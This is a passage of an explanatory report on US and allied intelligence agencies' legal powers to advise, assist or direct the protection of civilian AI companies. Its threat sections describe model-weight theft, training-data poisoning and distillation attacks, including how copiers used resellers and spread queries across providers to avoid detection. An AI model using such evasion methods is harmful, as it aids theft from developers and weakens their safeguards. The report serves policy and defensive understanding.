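# Intelligence agencies and the security of civilian AI: legal authority, guidance to companies, and oversight

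## Why intelligence agencies are involved in protecting civilian AI

A signals-intelligence agency collects foreign intelligence from communications and other electronic signals, such as radio traffic, phone calls, email and data passing between computers. The United States has the National Security Agency (NSA), and Britain has the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ). Each agency also has a second job, which is to stop foreign governments from collecting intelligence in this way from its own side. The NSA does this by managing the encryption on sensitive government communications and helping to secure the networks that carry them. Having both jobs in one agency is called the dual mission.

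In recent years, intelligence agencies' protective work has expanded to include artificial intelligence, including AI that private companies build and sell to the public. AI developers already have their own security staff, and they can report thefts to the police and ask civilian agencies for advice. The case for also involving an intelligence agency rests on what the companies now hold and who is trying to take it.

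### Code-making and code-breaking in one agency

The same military offices made and broke codes well before a single national agency did both. The US Navy's first code-breaking unit was a "Research Desk" inside the section that handled the Navy's own codes, according to Howe's *The Early History of NSA*. William Friedman, who built up the Army's code-breaking service between the world wars, had both made and broken ciphers.

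The national merger came in 1949 and was meant to save money. The Defense Department was trying to cut its budget while the newly independent Air Force wanted a costly code-breaking service of its own. Defense Secretary Louis Johnson ordered the Joint Chiefs of Staff to set up one agency for all three services, the Armed Forces Security Agency. The Joint Chiefs wrote both code-breaking and the protection of communications into its charter "from motives of economy and efficiency", in Howe's words. Until then, the services and their British allies had coordinated the two jobs through separate channels. Even after the merger, the agency kept its code-makers in Washington and its code-breakers across the river in Virginia.

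President Truman replaced that agency with the NSA in 1952. According to NSA's *Truman Memorandum*, his memorandum of October 24 made the new agency responsible for communications intelligence. Howe writes that the NSA also took on communications security, but only on an interim basis. More lasting arrangements came in 1957, when the National Security Council declared communications security a national responsibility that included the civilian parts of the government. The Defense Secretary then delegated his powers over it to the NSA's director. The NSA has therefore protected civilian government communications since the late 1950s. It began protecting private companies' systems later, and on a weaker legal basis.

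NSA later offered a better argument than thrift, describing signals intelligence and the protection of information as complementary in material for its fiftieth anniversary. Presumably, people who break into systems for a living know how systems fail, and an agency that reads an adversary's messages may learn whom the adversary plans to attack. Combining the two missions also creates a conflict, because an agency that finds a flaw in widely used software can report it for repair or keep it for spying.

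The NSA has still not settled how closely its offensive and defensive halves should work together. About a decade ago it tried to merge them, and current and former officials regard that reorganization as a failure, according to Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*. In September 2026 the agency's director, Army General Joshua Rudd, started another reorganization, which creates five centers, for China, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, combat support and global intelligence. The revived elite hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, will be part of the global intelligence center, so the hackers and the defenders will be in different centers under one director. Rudd also commands US Cyber Command, the military's force for operations in computer networks.

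### What an AI company has to protect

An AI company's most valuable asset is its trained model's weights, a very long list of numbers that fits on a handful of disks. Anyone who copies the file has the model without paying for the training. An attacker who can alter the training data can alter what the model learns. The algorithms, which are the methods and code behind the training, are also worth stealing, and an employee can carry some of them out in memory. Sabotaging the computing clusters, where specialized chips train and run the models, can halt the work. Attackers can also reach the deployed service, because it has to accept questions from strangers to earn money.

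Security specialists sort possible harms under confidentiality (nobody reads what they shouldn't), integrity (nobody changes what they shouldn't) and availability (the system works when needed). AI security applies these three aims to AI systems. *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* (Clark, 2023) reports that General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, described it more plainly as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing". Taken literally, this is very broad, because a model can do the wrong thing through bad training alone, without an attacker. The NSA's current page on the subject, *Super Intelligence Security Center*, keeps the phrase but narrows it in the next sentence to digital attacks, thefts and damage.

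Nakasone used the definition on September 28, 2023, when he announced the AI Security Center, a unit that brought together the NSA's work on the subject. The announcement followed an internal NSA study that identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge, according to SecurityWeek's *National Security Agency is Starting an Artificial Intelligence Security Center*. Nakasone placed the new unit inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, where the NSA already worked with private firms. Congress later wrote the AI Security Center into law.

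Officially, the Center's main customers are not civilian. Its stated purpose is the secure adoption of AI in national security systems, which are government systems that hold classified information or serve military and intelligence functions, and in the defense industrial base, the companies that supply the military. But MeriTalk's *NSA Launching New AI Security Center* reported that Nakasone also said the Center would help industry understand threats to its intellectual property. Civilian and national security AI are also hard to separate, because the government buys its most capable models from commercial developers. If an intelligence analyst and a member of the public use versions of the same model, a thief who copies the weights from the company has copied much of what the analyst relies on.

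The models' ability to hack has become a second reason for agencies to protect them. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can rapidly find weaknesses across computer networks, as a major driver of discussion inside the US government. Anyone who stole such a model could use it to break into other systems.

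### Who is after it

In 2023, Nakasone warned that adversaries, China in particular, could steal American advances in AI and corrupt the way Americans use them. Officials tend to stress the theft of model weights, but a recent case they have documented in detail took a different form.

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian body for cyber defense, published a joint advisory on distillation attacks. In such an attack, a developer sends many questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. This gives the new model some of the original's abilities without access to its weights. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*, the agencies named six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They said the companies had been extracting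 abilities from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that this had helped Chinese models narrow the gap at lower cost.

To get around geographic restrictions, the companies bought access through a gray market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers. They spread their requests across the model developers' own interfaces, cloud platforms and third-party services so that no single provider saw the whole pattern. They designed some of the questions to draw out the model's hidden reasoning, the working it does before answering, which is richer training material than the answer alone.

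Countering this copying only partly requires an intelligence agency. Companies can carry out most of the advisory's remedies using their own records: watching for accounts whose usage doesn't fit their subscription, looking for query volumes on an industrial scale, and subtly altering the answers that go to suspected copiers so that they make worse training data. It is harder for a company to see activity across providers, and the agencies urged developers, cloud platforms and resellers to pool what they see. It is also harder for a company to reach the agencies' judgment that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, because a developer's logs can show that someone is copying its model but not what officials in Beijing know.

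### What the agencies bring, and why they worry people

Intelligence agencies have information about attackers that civilian bodies can't match. A company sees what reaches its own network, while an agency that collects from the attackers' side may see their plan, their tools and their other targets. When Nakasone described the Center's work, he put "leveraging foreign intelligence insights" first.

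The NSA also has long experience building and testing defenses against governments, rather than ordinary criminals. According to Howe, the agency's protective side spent its early decades designing cipher systems, testing proposed ones, producing keys, and prescribing remedies when an enemy had compromised a system. Keeping a model's weights secret from a foreign state is a related problem. The agency has thousands of people with security clearances, who can handle classified reports about an attacker and discuss them with company staff who are also cleared.

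The NSA is far larger than the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the civilian office in the Commerce Department that tests AI models. The NSA probably has more than 30,000 employees, according to Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026). CAISI is small even compared with its British counterpart, which has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Transformer also credits CAISI, despite its size, with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, while the claim that the NSA has decades of expertise in AI comes from the agency itself.

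The first objection is secrecy. Truman created the NSA by a secret order in 1952, and the government's organization manual did not mention it until 1957. Today in Civil Liberties History's *Secret Truman Order Creates National Security Agency* dates the first public testimony by an NSA director to Congress to October 1975, during a Senate investigation of abuses by the intelligence agencies. The NSA is still secretive. In August 2026 its deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models and described its part in a new voluntary testing program, but would not say which companies had joined, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*.

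Domestic surveillance is the second source of distrust. In December 2005 the *New York Times* exposed illegal spying by the NSA under President George W. Bush. This history matters especially to AI companies because a popular AI service stores what millions of people have typed into it, often about their health, work or families. An agency that helps to secure such a service works close to those records, even if it never asks for them. Government Executive reports that President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security forbids the use of AI tools for unlawful surveillance of Americans. That restates a limit on the agencies' own use of AI but does not address what they might learn while helping a company.

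The NSA also has an interest in leaving some flaws unfixed so that it can exploit them. Its defenders and its hackers both work for General Rudd, and a company that shows the agency a weakness in its own systems has to trust that the defenders will hear about it first.

### Advising, assisting and directing

How much any of this matters to a company depends on whether it can say no. Three degrees of involvement are worth keeping apart.

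Advising means publishing or giving recommendations that the recipient may ignore. In April 2024, for example, the NSA published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, a guide for government offices and defense suppliers that run AI systems built by someone else. Other companies could read it too but did not have to follow it.

Assisting a company means working with it by consent. In the June 2026 memorandum, Trump told the Defense Secretary and General Rudd to work with private companies on security protocols against the theft and copying of advanced models. The instruction binds the officials, but developers can decline their help.

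To direct a company is to give it an order it must obey, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. No intelligence agency signed that order, and CAISI, the department's testing office, had only a peripheral role in the decision, according to Transformer.

The difficult boundary is between assisting companies and directing them. A company can formally decline an agency's request, but it may feel less free to do so when another part of the same government can take its product off the market.

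### The main US bodies

| Body | Where it sits | Role in AI security | Main lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Defense Department and intelligence community | Gathers intelligence on attackers; protects national security systems | Advice and help to companies; binding rules for national security systems |
| AI Security Center | Inside the NSA | Writes AI security guidance; works with companies | Advice and help |
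| CISA | Department of Homeland Security | Protects civilian federal systems; advises critical infrastructure | Advice to companies; binding directives to civilian federal agencies |
| CAISI | Commerce Department | Tests commercial models; leads unclassified evaluations | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Director of National Intelligence | Head of the intelligence community | Coordinates the intelligence agencies, including the NSA | Authority within government |

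On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (Mondaq, *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*). Official websites now list the NSA's unit as the Super Intelligence Security Center and CAISI as CAISSI. The order changed no statute, and for now the new term covers the same technology.

The division of labor among agencies is not clear-cut. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes that office as industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing commercial models. But Government Executive reports that in the June memorandum Trump also wanted close ties between AI companies and several other agencies, including the FBI and the offices of the National Cyber Director and the Director of National Intelligence. The White House's *National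 Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) was addressed to fifteen senior officials, but not to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department houses that office.

Intelligence officials gained more influence in October 2026, when Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a temporary Super Intelligence Force. It covers cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how AI companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The group has 120 days to produce recommendations, so they are due in early 2027 unless Trump extends its term.

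## What US law lets the NSA advise on and order

The NSA can issue binding orders only about national security systems, and those orders go to the heads of government agencies. For all other systems, it can advise and can help those who want it. A private AI developer's own servers are not normally national security systems, so the developer may decline the NSA's help. This limit dates from a dispute in the 1980s, when President Reagan gave the NSA a large role in securing government computers generally and Congress took much of that role away.

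### The dispute of the 1980s

On September 17, 1984, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*. He reasoned that computers and telecommunications were merging and that foreign governments already had the technology to exploit both. He also noted that records that reveal little individually can reveal secrets when enough of them are collected. He therefore ordered agencies to protect not only classified information but also "sensitive, but unclassified" information whose loss could harm national security.

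He named the NSA's director National Manager to run the program, answering to the Defense Secretary. The National Manager could examine government systems for weaknesses and review and approve all standards, techniques and equipment for securing them. The National Bureau of Standards, a civilian laboratory in the Commerce Department, could now issue computer security standards only if a steering group of senior officials approved them. The NSA's director was that group's executive secretary.

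Reagan asked much less of companies. He told officials to "encourage, advise, and, where appropriate, assist" businesses whose systems held information that mattered to national security. The new standards would bind only federal agencies, but Reagan wanted them written so that companies could easily adopt them voluntarily.

Clinton Brooks, a special assistant to the NSA's director, wrote in an internal memo that the agency had "engineered" the directive, according to *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a critical history by the Electronic Privacy Information Center. Brooks described the directive as giving the NSA responsibility for the security of all US information systems, which is more than Reagan's text gave it.

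EPIC adds that a second directive, from National Security Adviser John Poindexter, extended the NSA's authority to computers outside the government. This may also be overstated. The NSDD-145 steering group's policy on the subject, in a declassified notice to agency heads, was titled *Policy for Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information in Federal Government Telecommunications*. If this is the directive EPIC means, its title suggests that it applied to federal systems and would have reached private ones mainly through government contracts.

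In 1985 the GAO, Congress's audit office, complained that Reagan had not settled how the Defense Department and the civilian agencies should divide the work under the new arrangement. Congress settled the question with the Computer Security Act, which it passed in December 1987 and Reagan signed on January 8, 1988.

The U.S. Congress' *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988) made the National Bureau of Standards responsible for writing security standards for sensitive information in federal computers, including those that contractors ran for the government. These standards did not cover military, intelligence or classified systems. The Bureau had to draw on the NSA's technical guidelines, but only where it judged them suitable. The Commerce Secretary then decided which standards were compulsory. A president could overrule the Secretary, but had to do so personally and promptly notify Congress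 and the public, which made it hard to set aside the civilian standards in secret.

The NSA kept an advisory role. Agencies had to send it copies of their security plans "for advice and comment", but the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had the power to reject them. The NSA also got at least one seat on a new thirteen-member advisory board. The GAO had testified in early 1987 in support of the bill's purpose and observed that the bill still allowed full use of the NSA's technical expertise.

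Congress also specified that the act did not allow any federal agency to regulate the collection, use, transfer or sale of privately owned information. The Bureau could help companies apply its standards, but only if they asked.

The argument continued after the law passed. In 1989 the NSA signed a memorandum of understanding with the Bureau, which Congress had renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). EPIC regards the memorandum as the NSA's attempt to regain authority it had lost in Congress. The memorandum created a joint working group that later developed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device designed to let the government recover the keys. A civilian agency can therefore hold the legal authority and still depend heavily on the NSA, which has more experts.

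President George H. W. Bush brought presidential policy into line with the statute on July 5, 1990, through National Security Directive 42 (NSD-42), the White House's *National Policy for the Security of National Security Telecommunications and Information Systems* (1990). The directive rescinded NSDD-145, except for some programs already under way, and kept the NSA's director as National Manager, but only for national security systems. Bush stated that it gave no authority to issue policies or run programs for the security of "systems other than national security systems". Reagan's general instruction to advise and assist companies does not appear in the released text, but officials withheld about two paragraphs.

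### How the law divides the work now

The dividing line is now in Title 44 of the U.S. Code, mostly in provisions that Congress rewrote in 2014. Under that title, a system can be a national security system only if an agency uses or operates it, or a contractor or other organization does so on an agency's behalf.

The system must also meet one of two tests. The first is about its function: it must involve intelligence, cryptologic work related to national security, the command of military forces or a weapon, or be critical to the direct fulfillment of a military or intelligence mission. Routine payroll, finance and personnel systems do not count as critical. The second is about its contents, which procedures for classified information must protect at all times.

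A frontier model's importance to the country is therefore not enough. The leading developers' computing clusters may now be critical to American intelligence, but a cluster that a company runs for its own research and customers isn't run on an agency's behalf, and no official can change that by labeling it otherwise.

For the government's other systems, the same title lets OMB set policy and lets the Secretary of Homeland Security enforce it through CISA. The Secretary can issue a binding operational directive, which Congress defined as "a compulsory direction to an agency". If there is a substantial threat to an agency's information security, the Secretary can also issue an emergency directive telling the agency's head to take any lawful action on a system, including a system that "another entity" runs for the agency.

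The section on the Secretary's authority in the U.S. Code's *Title 44* sets conditions on the emergency power. The Secretary must give reasons, choose the least intrusive means and keep the order in force for as short a time as practicable. There must be procedures for protecting privacy and for notifying outside parties whom the order may affect, and Congress gets a yearly report. For a contractor, the power to require fixes covers only "that portion" of its system that serves the agency, so a cloud company with one federal customer among thousands does not open its whole business to federal orders.

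These civilian powers mostly do not cover national security systems. OMB may still oversee agencies' compliance and report to Congress about such systems, but the Secretary of Homeland Security may not issue directives for them. The Secretary also may not issue directives for other Defense Department and intelligence systems if a breach would debilitate those agencies' missions.

The U.S. Code's *National security systems* makes the head of each agency, rather than the NSA, responsible for protecting the agency's own national security systems, under standards "issued in accordance with law and as directed by the President". The NSA's power to give orders comes mainly from how presidents have used that phrase, so a later president can expand, reduce or reassign it without a vote in Congress. NIST's role is harder for a president to change, because the U.S. Code's *Computer standards program*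 (2020) makes it responsible for the standards for all agency and contractor systems "other than national security systems", and a president would need Congress to repeal that.

### What the NSA may do for others

The White House's *Executive Order 12333* (1981), the basic presidential order on intelligence work, makes the NSA's director the National Manager for national security systems "as established in law and policy". Reagan signed the order, and later presidents amended it. The quoted phrase refers to whatever statutes and directives are in force and adds no power of its own.

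The order is more useful as a basis for helping other agencies. It lets intelligence agencies lend equipment, technical knowledge and experts to any federal department, though their own lawyers must approve each loan of experts. They may also give other help to civil authorities if no law forbids it. CISA or NIST can therefore get help from the NSA on work that remains their own.

The order provides for sharing intelligence with private bodies, as the law or the president directs, and for contracts with them, but it does not require a company to accept either. An American corporation counts as a "United States person", so the NSA may collect information about it only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. One permitted ground for collection is the corporation's consent. A developer that invites the NSA to examine its security should therefore settle in advance what the agency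 may keep, because consent to the visit may also count as consent to collection.

The government does have one way to compel companies on the NSA's behalf, but it serves the foreign intelligence half of the agency's dual mission. NSA's *Operating Under Legal Authorities* lists the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, under which the government can make American service providers help collect communications, with approval and oversight from a special court. The law gives the NSA no authority to make a company patch its servers or secure its model weights.

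### NSPM-12 and who gives the orders

Under NSD-42, the National Manager could set minimum standards and inspect systems but had no express power to order an agency to act. President Biden added that power in January 2022 with National Security Memorandum 8 (NSM-8), *Improving the Cybersecurity of National Security, Department of Defense, and Intelligence Community Systems*. In an accompanying summary, the White House said the power was modeled on the one Homeland Security already had over civilian agencies.

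Biden authorized the National Manager to issue two kinds of order. The National Manager could issue an emergency directive in response to a substantial threat, or to intelligence that an adversary had the ability and intent to attack. A binding operational directive was a standing order against any known or reasonably suspected threat. For systems under the Defense Secretary or the Director of National Intelligence, the National Manager had to coordinate this second kind of directive with that official. Both kinds went to the head of an agency and also covered systems "used or operated by another entity on behalf of an agency".

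President Trump rescinded NSD-42 and NSM-8 on June 12, 2026, and replaced them with National Security Presidential Memorandum 12 (NSPM-12), *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems*. The main change is that the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body whose earlier form drafted policy under NSD-42, now issues the standing orders. Agencies that own or operate national security systems must comply with the committee's directives.

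The new Committee is small. A member of the National Security Council staff chairs it, and it has four members:

- the Defense Secretary, acting through the department's chief information officer
- the Director of National Intelligence, acting through the intelligence community's chief information officer
- the director of OMB, acting through the federal chief information officer
- the NSA's director, acting through the Deputy National Manager

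Under NSD-42, the committee had 21 voting representatives besides its chair, including ones from Transportation and the Treasury. The Commerce Secretary had a vote then, but now can only recommend an adviser, and the same limit applies to CISA's director. Trump let the committee set its own operating procedures, so the memorandum itself does not settle whether the other members can outvote the NSA.

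The NSA had already held the power to issue emergency directives since 2022, and it has now lost the power to issue standing ones. Trump gave the Committee 90 days to decide which of the NSA's existing standing directives to keep and turn into its own, after which the NSA was to withdraw them. That period ended on September 10, 2026. Early accounts made the change sound like a gain for the NSA. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Defends America's Warfighters and Intelligence Officers* says the memorandum empowers the agency's director, although it also assigns binding directives to the Committee. *New Presidential Memorandum Imposes Sweeping Cybersecurity Requirements on National Security Systems*, a National Law Review article from August 2026, singles out the emergency directive as particularly significant.

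The NSA still has a good deal of influence over orders that it no longer signs. Its staff make up the Committee's permanent secretariat, so they probably draft many of the directives. The agency also sets minimum requirements for encryption on national security systems, assesses the security of those systems across the government, and may lend staff to the federal chief information officer to help oversee civilian agencies.

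Trump's NSPM-12 took away the NSA's power to issue routine orders but left it the power to issue emergency ones, and the NSA may now have more freedom in using that power. Biden's NSM-8 required procedures for emergency directives that covered privacy and civil liberties, notice to outside parties, minimal disruption and the shortest practicable duration. NSPM-12's section on the same power has no such list. The trigger is also slightly wider, since NSM-8 required a threat, a vulnerability or an incident, and a "risk" that poses a substantial threat is now enough. The NSA may well keep following the old procedures, but the presidential instruction that required them is gone.

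### How far an order reaches into a company

Under NSPM-12, the NSA addresses an emergency directive to the head of an agency, through that agency's information or security chief. The agency must then act on its system, wherever the system is, and a company that runs the system will get its instructions from the agency. The phrase about systems "used or operated by another entity" attracted attention because it appears to let the NSA command private firms. National Law Review warns contractors that a directive "can flow directly" to them without their consent, which is sound as a practical warning, although the legal route is less direct.

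The company's duty to obey comes mostly from its contract with the agency, so if it objected, its dispute would be with the agency over what it had agreed to do. The NSA does not become the company's regulator. In practice, few contractors would refuse an urgent security instruction on a classified system, because they would risk losing the work.

Congress had also used the phrase before either memorandum, in 2015, when it gave Homeland Security its emergency power over civilian agencies' systems. Trump repeated it for the NSA's emergency directives but left it out of the clause on the Committee's standing directives. The omission probably changes little, because the statutory definition of a national security system already includes systems that contractors run for agencies.

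The White House text requires the Committee to request security baselines from cloud providers accredited to host national security systems. The article also reports that these providers "must submit" the baselines within 120 days, but the memorandum does not itself compel them to. A provider that wants to keep its accreditation will no doubt answer the request.

NSD-42 is no longer in force, and neither is Bush's sentence explicitly denying any authority over other systems. The limit remains because Trump's memorandum confines the powers to issue directives and set standards to national security systems, and the statutes still give the other federal systems to OMB, Homeland Security and NIST. The memorandum lets the National Manager "partner and collaborate" with the private sector and academia, but only to carry out duties under the memorandum. That clause is a reasonable basis for working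 with a developer whose model runs on classified networks, but it would be a very weak basis for supervising a developer with no government business.

### Two statutes about AI

Neither NSPM-12 nor the older laws give the NSA special powers over AI. Congress has passed two provisions on the NSA's work in AI security, but they place no requirements on developers.

The first is section 6504 of the intelligence authorization act for fiscal 2025, from December 2024. The text is in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")*. Congress gave the NSA's director 90 days to establish the AI Security Center, which already existed, and assigned the center three functions. It develops guidance against "counter-artificial intelligence", meaning techniques for extracting information about an AI system or learning to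 manipulate it to undermine its security. It promotes secure adoption of AI in national security systems and the defense industry, which was already its stated purpose. It also performs "such other functions as the Director considers appropriate".

That last clause is broad enough to cover much that Congress did not list, such as helping with voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409, Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models. But it governs only how the director assigns work inside the NSA. It does not let the director impose new duties on the public, or let the Center do anything the NSA could not already lawfully do. The risk is that the Center's work could expand a long way without another vote in Congress, while remaining formally voluntary.

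The director may not close the Center until three years after enactment, in late December 2027. At least six months before closing it, the director must send the congressional intelligence committees a report explaining the decision, the Center's effectiveness, and how the agency would otherwise use the resources. The committees cannot veto the closure. The section does not close the Center automatically, so it continues unless a director closes it.

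A year later Congress gave the Center another function, developing guidance to defend AI technologies from theft by hostile states. The provision is Section 6601 of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, which became law on December 18, 2025. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) reproduces it. The director must identify weaknesses in advanced AI, with a focus on theft and sabotage, and the parts of the supply chain and of a product's development that would help an adversary catch up or break in if it got access to them. The guidance must also cover strategies for detecting, responding to and recovering from attacks.

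This brings the NSA much closer to commercial developers, who hold most of the advanced AI worth stealing. While preparing the guidance, the director may collaborate with companies and researchers on "model safety and security", which covers more than theft, and may give them computing resources. Congress specified that this collaboration is "on a voluntary basis".

The director must publish the guidance, but may do so in classified or unclassified form and chooses whom to share it with. The section sets no deadline. The director could comply by sending a classified document to a few large companies, and a small developer without cleared staff might never see it.

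Neither section requires a developer to adopt the guidance, report a breach, admit an inspector or hand over a model, and neither contains a penalty. AGORA classifies both as applying primarily to the government rather than the private sector. An agency could still make the guidance binding on a company by making compliance a condition of buying its model, but the company would have agreed to that obligation by contract.

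### One model in four settings

To see how these rules fit together, suppose a developer offers the same model to the public, a hospital, a civilian agency and an intelligence agency. Suppose also that the NSA learns from intercepted messages that a foreign government can make the model reveal documents its users have entered.

| Where the model runs | Who may advise or assist | Who may order what |
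|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot on the developer's servers | NSA, CISA and CAISI | None of these bodies may order a fix |
| Private hospital | NSA and CISA | Neither may order a fix; the health department enforces security rules for patient records |
| Civilian agency, for unclassified work | NIST, CISA and, if the agency or CISA wants it, NSA | OMB sets policy; Homeland Security, through CISA, can issue binding and emergency directives to the agency |
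| Classified cloud for an intelligence agency | NSA | The Committee on National Security Systems can issue standing directives to the agency, and the NSA's director emergency ones |

The NSA can warn the public chatbot's developer, if it can do so without exposing how it learned of the problem, and can offer to help with a fix. CISA can publish an alert, and CAISI can test the model if the developer agrees. The developer can still leave the chatbot running. Other departments have powers for other purposes, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department used in June 2026, but the NSA has none of these powers.

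The hospital uses the model to summarize patients' notes. A leak would be more serious there, but the NSA's legal position is the same because a private hospital is not a federal agency. CISA advises hospitals as part of the country's critical infrastructure. The Department of Health and Human Services enforces security rules for electronic patient records and can act against a hospital that fails to protect them, and often against a vendor that handles them for the hospital. If the Department of Veterans Affairs runs the hospital, CISA can issue orders covering its systems, because the department is a federal agency.

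Suppose the Agriculture Department uses the model to sort grant applications. CISA can prepare an emergency directive for Homeland Security to send to the Agriculture Secretary, requiring the department to disconnect the model or install a fix. The directive can also cover the part of the developer's system that serves the department. The NSA can supply the intelligence behind the directive and lend experts to CISA, but it cannot issue the directive.

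If the department has a dedicated copy of the model under contract, the developer is fairly clearly operating a system on the department's behalf. That is much harder to argue if staff subscribe to the same service as everyone else. Even then, CISA can get the result it needs, because the department can stop its staff from using the service.

In the classified cloud, the NSA's director can act as National Manager. The director can issue an emergency directive based on intelligence that an adversary is able and intends to attack a national security system, even if nobody has yet broken in. The director can tell the head of the intelligence agency to take the model offline, and the agency passes the instruction to the company that runs the cloud. If the weakness looks lasting, the Committee can then issue a standing directive for every agency that uses such models in its national security systems.

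The weights file may be identical in all four places. The NSA can order an agency to secure the copy in the classified cloud within hours, but it can only recommend better security for the original on the developer's own servers. A foreign intelligence service that wants the model would presumably target whichever copy is easier to steal.

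## How other countries divide the work

Other governments have also had to decide whether the agency that breaks into foreign systems should protect companies at home, a question Congress and the White House fought over in the 1980s. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the NSA's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, each put the national cyber-security centre inside the signals-intelligence agency. France and Germany keep the two apart. The United States falls between these two models, because the NSA does both intelligence and security work but a civilian agency, CISA, advises critical infrastructure.

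| Country | Main signals-intelligence agency | National cyber-security body | Where that body sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | GCHQ | UK NCSC | Inside GCHQ |
| Canada | Communications Security Establishment (CSE) | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Inside CSE |
| Australia | Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) | Australian Cyber Security Centre | Inside ASD |
| New Zealand | Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB) | National Cyber Security Centre | Inside GCSB |
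| France | DGSE, the foreign intelligence service | ANSSI | Under the prime minister |
| Germany | BND, the foreign intelligence service | BSI | Under the Interior Ministry |

Legislators wrote most of the relevant laws without AI in mind, so an AI company's legal position depends on how well it fits older categories, such as data processing or critical infrastructure.

### Help from the signals agency

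Britain gives its agency, GCHQ, the most freedom to choose whom it helps. As first passed, section 3 of the *Intelligence Services Act 1994* let GCHQ advise the armed forces, government departments and any other organisation chosen by a procedure that the prime minister specified. Parliament later removed that procedure, and since February 13, 2017, the Act has let GCHQ give "advice and assistance" on protecting information to other organisations, individuals or the general public "in such cases as it considers appropriate". The UK NCSC had opened inside GCHQ a few months earlier.

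The new wording covers recipients "in the United Kingdom or elsewhere", so GCHQ can help a developer in San Francisco as well as one in London. The Act limits GCHQ's collection to the purposes of national security, economic well-being and serious crime, but it does not limit its advice to those purposes.

Section 3 does not oblige anyone to take the advice. Ministers and sector regulators can compel companies, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, kept that arrangement. As introduced, the bill would bring large data centres under regulation and let ministers direct regulated companies on national security grounds. Companies would send incident reports to the UK NCSC as well as to their regulator, which would give GCHQ more information but no power to give orders.

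Canada defines its agency's role more tightly. The *Communications Security Establishment Act*, in force since August 1, 2019, makes CSE the country's signals-intelligence agency and its "technical authority for cybersecurity and information assurance". CSE may provide "advice, guidance and services" to protect federal systems. It may do the same for other systems once the responsible minister, normally the defence minister, has designated them as important to the government. The minister can designate a whole class at once, so one order could cover every large AI data centre in the country.

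The Communications Security Establishment (CSE) can enter a designated company's network and collect data there only if the owner or operator has asked for help in writing and the minister has authorised it. An independent commissioner must normally approve the authorisation. In an emergency, the minister can act without the commissioner for up to five days, but the written request is still required. CSE's own *Proposed Authorities & Capabilities for CSE* (2017) had proposed the request condition, listing the deployment of its tools on non-government systems "upon request".

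The Canadian Act also lets CSE test software for vulnerabilities without a request from the owner, so CSE could presumably examine any commercial model it can buy access to. Bill C-8, which the Canadian government introduced in June 2025, proposed requiring operators in banking, telecommunications, energy and transport to report incidents to CSE and obey cyber-security directions from the cabinet. The bill's list of vital services did not include AI.

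New Zealand's law allows its signals intelligence agency, the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), to do more than the agency publicly describes. The *Intelligence and Security Act 2017* says the GCSB specialises in signals intelligence and in "information assurance and cybersecurity activities". The bureau may help public authorities and anyone else the minister approves, and may do "everything that is necessary or desirable" to protect communications and information systems of importance to the government. With an official authorisation, it can act without the owner's consent or carry out activities that would otherwise be unlawful. According to Cybil Portal's *New Zealand*, however, the bureau's cyber-security centre works only with the consent of the organisations concerned. A government could change that policy without amending the Act.

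The *Intelligence Services Act 2001* gives the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) a similar advisory job. Under section 7, ASD may "provide material, advice and other assistance" on the security of information that people process, store or send electronically. A private company qualifies if, for example, the help protects interstate or foreign trade, or if ASD delivers it over a telephone or similar service. These conditions reflect the limited list of subjects on which Australia's federal parliament may legislate. An AI company that sells its product online would easily qualify.

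### When ASD can enter a company's systems

Australia goes furthest of the four in a separate law, the *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018*. Parliament added an emergency regime to it in 2021 that lets ministers, after several required steps, authorise ASD to work on a private company's computers against the company's wishes.

1. The head of the Department of Home Affairs, called the Secretary, applies to the minister. The minister must be satisfied that an incident has happened, is happening or is imminent, and that it affects or is likely to affect a critical infrastructure asset. There must be a material risk of serious harm to Australia's stability, defence or national security, or a link to a declared national emergency. The minister must also conclude that no existing regulatory system could deal with the incident effectively.
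2. The minister considers whether an order to the company would be enough. The Secretary can, with authorisation, order a company to do something or stop doing it if the company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps itself. Disobeying such an order can bring two years in prison.
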